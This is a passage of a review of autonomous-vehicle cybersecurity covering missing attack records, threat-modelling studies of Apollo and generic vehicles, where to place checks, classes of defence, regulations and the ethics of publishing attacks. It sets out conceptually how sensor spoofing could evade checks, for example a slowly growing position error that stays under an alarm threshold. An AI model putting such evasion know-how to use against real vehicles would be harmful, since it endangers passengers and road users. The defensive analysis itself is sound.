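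Even a complete search of the public record might miss an attack. Suppose an attacker used a phantom obstacle to make a car brake, and the vehicle behind ran into it. The car's records might show only that the software detected an object and braked for it. An investigator would probably need the raw sensor data and a reason to suspect an attack before recognising one. As an illustration, if five such crashes had happened and each had a 10% chance of being recognised and made public, there would be a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) that none appeared in the public record.

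Less serious incidents can also be missing from official records. The Denver district attorney's office said it did not believe a crime had taken place, because there was no damage, although Waymo put its costs at about $2,000. Without a prosecution, no court will make findings on how the cars responded.

The tests on production cars have a similar gap. Wang, Xie and colleagues told the manufacturers about their results and, under their agreement with the companies, did not reveal which car was which. This protects owners of the vulnerable model from copycat attacks, but those owners can't find out from the paper that their car is affected, and other researchers can't check whether the manufacturer has fixed the vulnerability.

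Attacks don't accumulate with distance the way malfunctions do, so mileage is a poor basis for an attack rate. Stumpf reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, and dividing malfunctions by miles would give a useful failure rate. But in Denver, one man apparently accounts for about 30 incidents in three months, and the count could drop to zero or double depending on what he does next.

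## Use in risk assessment and in placing defences

A carmaker has no usable rate of real attacks, so it has to use a threat model to decide where to put its defences. The simplest kind lists what could go wrong with each component. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) uses STRIDE to build one for a generic autonomous vehicle. *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis Using a Model-Based Methodology* (Dantas, Barner and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a program to compute the routes by which an attacker could affect Baidu's Apollo.

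*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) combines STRIDE with a public catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides the vehicle into layers and pairs each layer's threats with defences.

| Study | System modelled | Threats found | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
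| Wong Paz and colleagues | Generic autonomous vehicle | 42: 17 tampering, 7 spoofing, 7 denial of service, 6 information disclosure, 5 elevation of privilege | None reported |
| Dantas and colleagues | Apollo 7.0.0 | 246 attack paths: 152 from outside the vehicle, 94 from inside its software | Comparison with published attacks; some paths followed into the code |
| Marques and colleagues | Headlamp system | 2, both through Bluetooth: 1 spoofing, 1 denial of service | Comparison with a worked example in ISO/SAE 21434 |
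| *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* | Vehicle in seven layers | One entry per layer, with no total | Two detection methods tested on a small-scale car |

### From a list of threats to a set of paths

The component list includes threats that the action-flow model would miss because they do not start from a sensor, such as stolen cloud data, false update notices and malicious insiders at the factory. It does not describe what happens after a component fails.

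Wong Paz and colleagues rank threats with DREAD, which averages scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Six threats tie for the top score of 3.8, including false satellite signals and a breach of cloud data. The damage scores are even odder, with 4 for the data breach and 3 for an attacker taking over the steering. Of the 42 threats, 34 get a 4 for damage, so the damage score barely separates them. Following each threat to its effect on the car's motion would at least distinguish the ones that can cause a crash.

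Dantas and colleagues work back from possible crashes to the attacks that could cause them. They read Apollo's code by hand to find which data each component publishes and receives, and built a model with 61 components. A safety analysis of this model identified four hazards and 21 ways they could arise. For example, the planning component might send the controller a wrong trajectory, bringing the car too close to other vehicles. Their program marks everything an attacker could reach, then searches for routes to the data involved in these hazards. The computation takes little more than a second.

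Because every path leads to a hazard, an analyst can check that the security work covers each cause the safety team identified. The safety team's severity ratings are harder to reuse for attacks. A wrong route is a fairly mild hazard if it results from a malfunction, since it may be easy to control, but Dantas and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose the route to hijack the passengers.

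There are fewer distinct attacks than the 246 paths, because eighteen of the paths run from the satellite receiver to the same position estimate by different routes. The researchers based the model's layout of computers and gateways for Apollo's software on industry trends, and another layout could give a different total. The program tracks which data a component receives but not what the component does with them, so some paths may be blocked in practice.

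Ten of the 14 paths in the paper's table of examples match published attacks. This is weaker support than it looks, because the researchers drew on much the same literature when they wrote the rules for what an attacker can do. Their reading of Apollo's code is better evidence, because they followed some of the unreported paths into it and found a component that lets data from one source overwrite data from another. They do not report testing these paths in a simulator or a car.

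Marques and colleagues take both of their threats from an annex to ISO/SAE 21434. In one, a false signal travels from the navigation unit through a gateway to the headlamp switch, the lights go out at night, and the car may hit a tree. Their method gives this threat a risk value of 3, and the standard gives it 4. In the other, a flood of messages leaves the headlamps stuck on low beam, and the method and the standard both give a value of 2.

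That agreement depends on the method's questionable choice to add an attack's likelihood to the skill it requires, which makes an attack that takes more skill count as more feasible. If the skill scale were reversed, the second threat would score 3 and no longer match. The severity score is also a general one from the catalogue, so it would be the same if the Bluetooth connection led only to the radio. A catalogue can supply the attacker's steps, but an analyst still has to work out their effect on the particular vehicle.

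Of the four studies, only the layered study includes physical tests, and these assess two detectors, not the threat table. One detector looks for abnormal behaviour when a laser blinds the car's depth camera. In cross-validation on 88,976 samples, the best version caught 89% of the attack samples, and about one alarm in five was false. A further test missed no attacks and misclassified 4% of normal samples, but the researchers chose the alarm threshold using those same samples. The other detector compares the perception software with a trusted fingerprint, and it caught every change the researchers made. Neither detector was tested against sensor spoofing, since the attacks on the first blinded a sensor and those on the second changed software inside the car.

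None of the four studies reports that a design team moved a defence because of the study's model, and none compares the decisions of teams with and without a map of chains. The argument for using chain-based maps in engineering therefore depends on what the maps show.

### Where to put a check

Dantas and colleagues noticed that many of their outside paths begin with the same few steps. One gateway carries data from the satellite receiver and a front camera, and one connection carries data from both radars. Countermeasures at these two points would cover 62 of the 152 outside paths.

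They suggest firewalls there, which are suited to stopping an intruder who sends messages of the wrong kind. A firewall would do little about a counterfeit satellite signal, because the message comes from the car's own receiver in the proper format and only the position in it is false. Digital signatures in principle address all 94 inside paths, with some loss of speed, but they have the same limitation because localization would sign a false position just as it would a true one. A shared point on the map is therefore a good place for a check only if the check can detect the false data.

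In the action-flow model, a check covers more flows the closer it is to the end of the chain. The counts below come from the published list of 44 flows.

| Position of the check | Flows covered | What a check could compare |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | 8 | Signal properties |
| Object detection | 18 | Objects seen by different sensors |
| Localization | 32 | Position, speed and map |
| Motion planning | 38 | Planned path and safety limits |
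| Motion controller | 44 | Command and the vehicle's response |

Localization seems an attractive compromise. Four sensors feed it, and protecting them separately would take four kinds of defence. But coverage has to be weighed against how well the check works. If a check at function $g$ catches a share $d_g$ of the errors that reach it, then in the terms of the earlier risk formula it removes

$$\Delta R = d_g \sum_{f \ni g} p_f\, q_f\, h_f$$

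where the sum runs over the flows that pass through $g$. Suppose a check on the satellite receiver catches 90% of false signals, while a check on the position estimate catches 50% of false positions from any source. If all 32 flows carry equal risk, the receiver check removes 22.5% of the total and the localization check removes 50%. If satellite signals account for 80% of the risk, the receiver check removes 72% and is the better choice. The two break even when satellite signals account for about 56%. These detection rates are invented, but they show why a count of flows can't settle the matter without some idea of which sensor people are likely to attack.

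A later check is also likely to miss small errors. Suppose it compares each new position with the previous one plus the distance the car should have covered, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 50 centimetres. An error that grows by two centimetres per update never triggers it. At ten updates a second, the position is wrong by two metres after ten seconds, which is more than half a lane width. Zhang and colleagues note that satellite spoofing often starts with a subtle error because a small error can get past the filter that combines the sensors.

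The remedy is to check the position against something that doesn't depend on it. Zhang and colleagues cite a defence that uses lane detection to catch sideways position errors. If localization puts the car in the centre of its lane but the camera shows a lane marking under the wheels, one of them is wrong. This check would not help in the earlier example, where localization put the car one block ahead, because the lanes on both blocks may look alike. It would also be less reliable if localization used the same camera.

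Once an error reaches localization, it may be unclear which sensor caused it. If a check at the satellite receiver raises an alarm, the software can ignore the receiver, but an alarm on the combined position leaves the car without a reliable position. If the car responds by stopping, every false alarm creates a hazard. There is a good case for using both checks, because the receiver check can identify the source and the localization check can catch errors from sensors that have no check of their own.

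### Seven classes of defence

Zhang and colleagues sort published defences by the part of the error-propagation graph they act on.

| Defence | What it weakens | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor hardware and raw signals | The attack itself, before it becomes an error | Specific to one kind of sensor; stronger or adaptive attackers can get round it |
| Perception fusion | The link from one sensor's detection error to the combined detection | Adaptive attacks can bias the combined result |
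| Localization fusion | The link from one sensor's position or motion error to the combined position | As for perception fusion |
| Model robustness | Errors in the output of neural networks | Many methods carry no guarantee; adaptive attacks remain a problem |
| Consistency checks | Detection and tracking errors | Work best outdoors, where there is plenty to compare |
| Control-software monitoring | The planning error | Works best on large or persistent deviations and may miss subtle ones |
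| Cooperation between vehicles | Satellite-positioning and detection errors | Depends on communication quality and on trusting the other vehicles |

Sensor hardware defences include timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting in newer LiDAR units, shielding for motion sensors, and multiple satellite receivers whose readings can be compared. Robustness methods include training a network on altered inputs. A consistency check might test whether an object in the LiDAR data casts the shadow that a solid object would. In a cooperative scheme, nearby vehicles compare what they detect, but *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* notes that this does not help when the car is out of communication range.

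Unlike a plain list of defences, the graph shows that a defence doesn't have to eliminate an error, only make it fail the next condition on its path. In the earlier example of the false vehicle, the route through prediction requires an error that persists in every frame. A consistency check after tracking would break this route if it removed the phantom from some frames. The same check before tracking may have no effect, because under the rules, tracking can turn an intermittent error back into a persistent one. To break the route there, the check would have to reduce the phantom to isolated frames.

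The survey doesn't estimate how much each class of defence reduces the chance that an error gets through, so an engineer can't use it to compare the value of, for example, better LiDAR hardware and a monitor on the planner. Its table of defences also appears to swap the labels for radar and satellite attacks, so anyone using the table should check its entries against the list of attacks.

Combining classes of defence helps only if they fail for different reasons. If one defence misses 10% of attacks, another misses 50%, and their failures are independent, together they miss 5%. An attacker who knows both would look for an error that passes both. For instance, a small, steady position error could pass the fusion filter without triggering a monitor that responds only to large deviations.

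### Monitoring across flows

Xu and colleagues suggest a defence based on their model, in which each function has its own monitor and the software combines the results from different flows to detect anomalies. They contrast this with the defences of Yan, Shin and colleagues, which protect each part separately.

Suppose again that a false position puts the car one block ahead. A monitor on localization may miss the error because the coordinates are plausible and change smoothly, and a monitor on object detection may miss it too. But the map shows a traffic light at the false position, and the camera shows none. Only software that compares the two flows can detect this conflict. It would also have to allow for ordinary causes, such as an outdated map or a lorry blocking the view.

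Xu and colleagues left the proposal for a monitor on every function as future work, and the later survey of defences doesn't describe any system as an implementation of it. The closest may be PhyScout, a 2024 detector by a team that includes four of the six authors. Zhang and colleagues list it as a consistency check that works across sensor types, among methods that test whether objects move smoothly and plausibly. Such a check is related to the proposal but doesn't by itself amount to a monitor on every function.

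The layered study proposes a similar component, a "cross-layer coordinator", which would monitor all the layers for anomalies and switch to backup modules. Its experiments tested the switch to a backup after software tampering. In one run, the small car kept driving on its backup perception software and stopped correctly at a stop sign. The experiments did not test whether comparing layers would expose a false reading that looked normal within each layer.

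### What the rules ask for

ISO/SAE 21434 covers a vehicle from concept to decommissioning. As Marques and colleagues explain, it sets out a workflow without prescribing a method for finding attack paths, and it has no requirements specific to autonomous vehicles. The analyst can rate an attack's feasibility by how remotely someone could carry it out, or by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment it takes. After the risk assessment, the manufacturer sets cybersecurity goals. The standard recommends a written case, with evidence, that the system is secure.

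The headlamp example shows that this workflow can trace an attack to a physical result. However, the workflow doesn't require an analyst to trace a false LiDAR reading through each function. A team could satisfy it with a short path from "attacker deceives the sensor" to "car brakes", without examining the tracking, prediction or planning in between.

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity and must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, including those from interactions between its parts. The regulation's annex of threats includes false satellite-positioning messages. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, refers to Regulation 155 for evidence that the system's security measures work. Neither regulation requires the manufacturer to trace a false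 reading through named functions to the vehicle's motion.

Flow maps are therefore optional under all three, though they fit the requirement to consider interactions better than a component list does. Much of the work may already be done, because safety engineers have to ask what happens when one function sends another a wrong value. Dantas and colleagues show that a security team can reuse those answers.

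### Publishing attacks that nobody has demonstrated

A list of undemonstrated attacks helps defenders decide what to test first, and it could help attackers in the same way. Xu and colleagues published all 77 of their undemonstrated vectors. They hope that practitioners will use the model to inspect their own designs, and that other researchers will improve the attacks and develop defences.

Zhang and colleagues discuss the risk in an ethics statement. They say they kept their descriptions conceptual, left out step-by-step instructions and hardware configurations, and emphasised the conditions that make attacks impractical. They plan to release the code for their three trials, but distinguish it from anything that would make a physical attack easier to reproduce.

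The distinction is reasonable, because knowing that a sensor can affect a function is a small part of carrying out an attack. Even a full paper was often not enough for Kim and colleagues at first, and an entry in a grid contains far less. The entry is also of limited value to defenders, because it doesn't show which attacks are likely to work. Publishing a tested method gives both attackers and defenders much more information.

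It is also harder to tell whom to warn after threat modelling than after testing production cars. Zhang and colleagues identified no vulnerability in a specific deployed system, so they had no particular company to notify. They commit to coordinating with affected vendors if later work finds such a vulnerability. A weakness in the standard software structure could affect many manufacturers at once, including some with closed software that only they can check.
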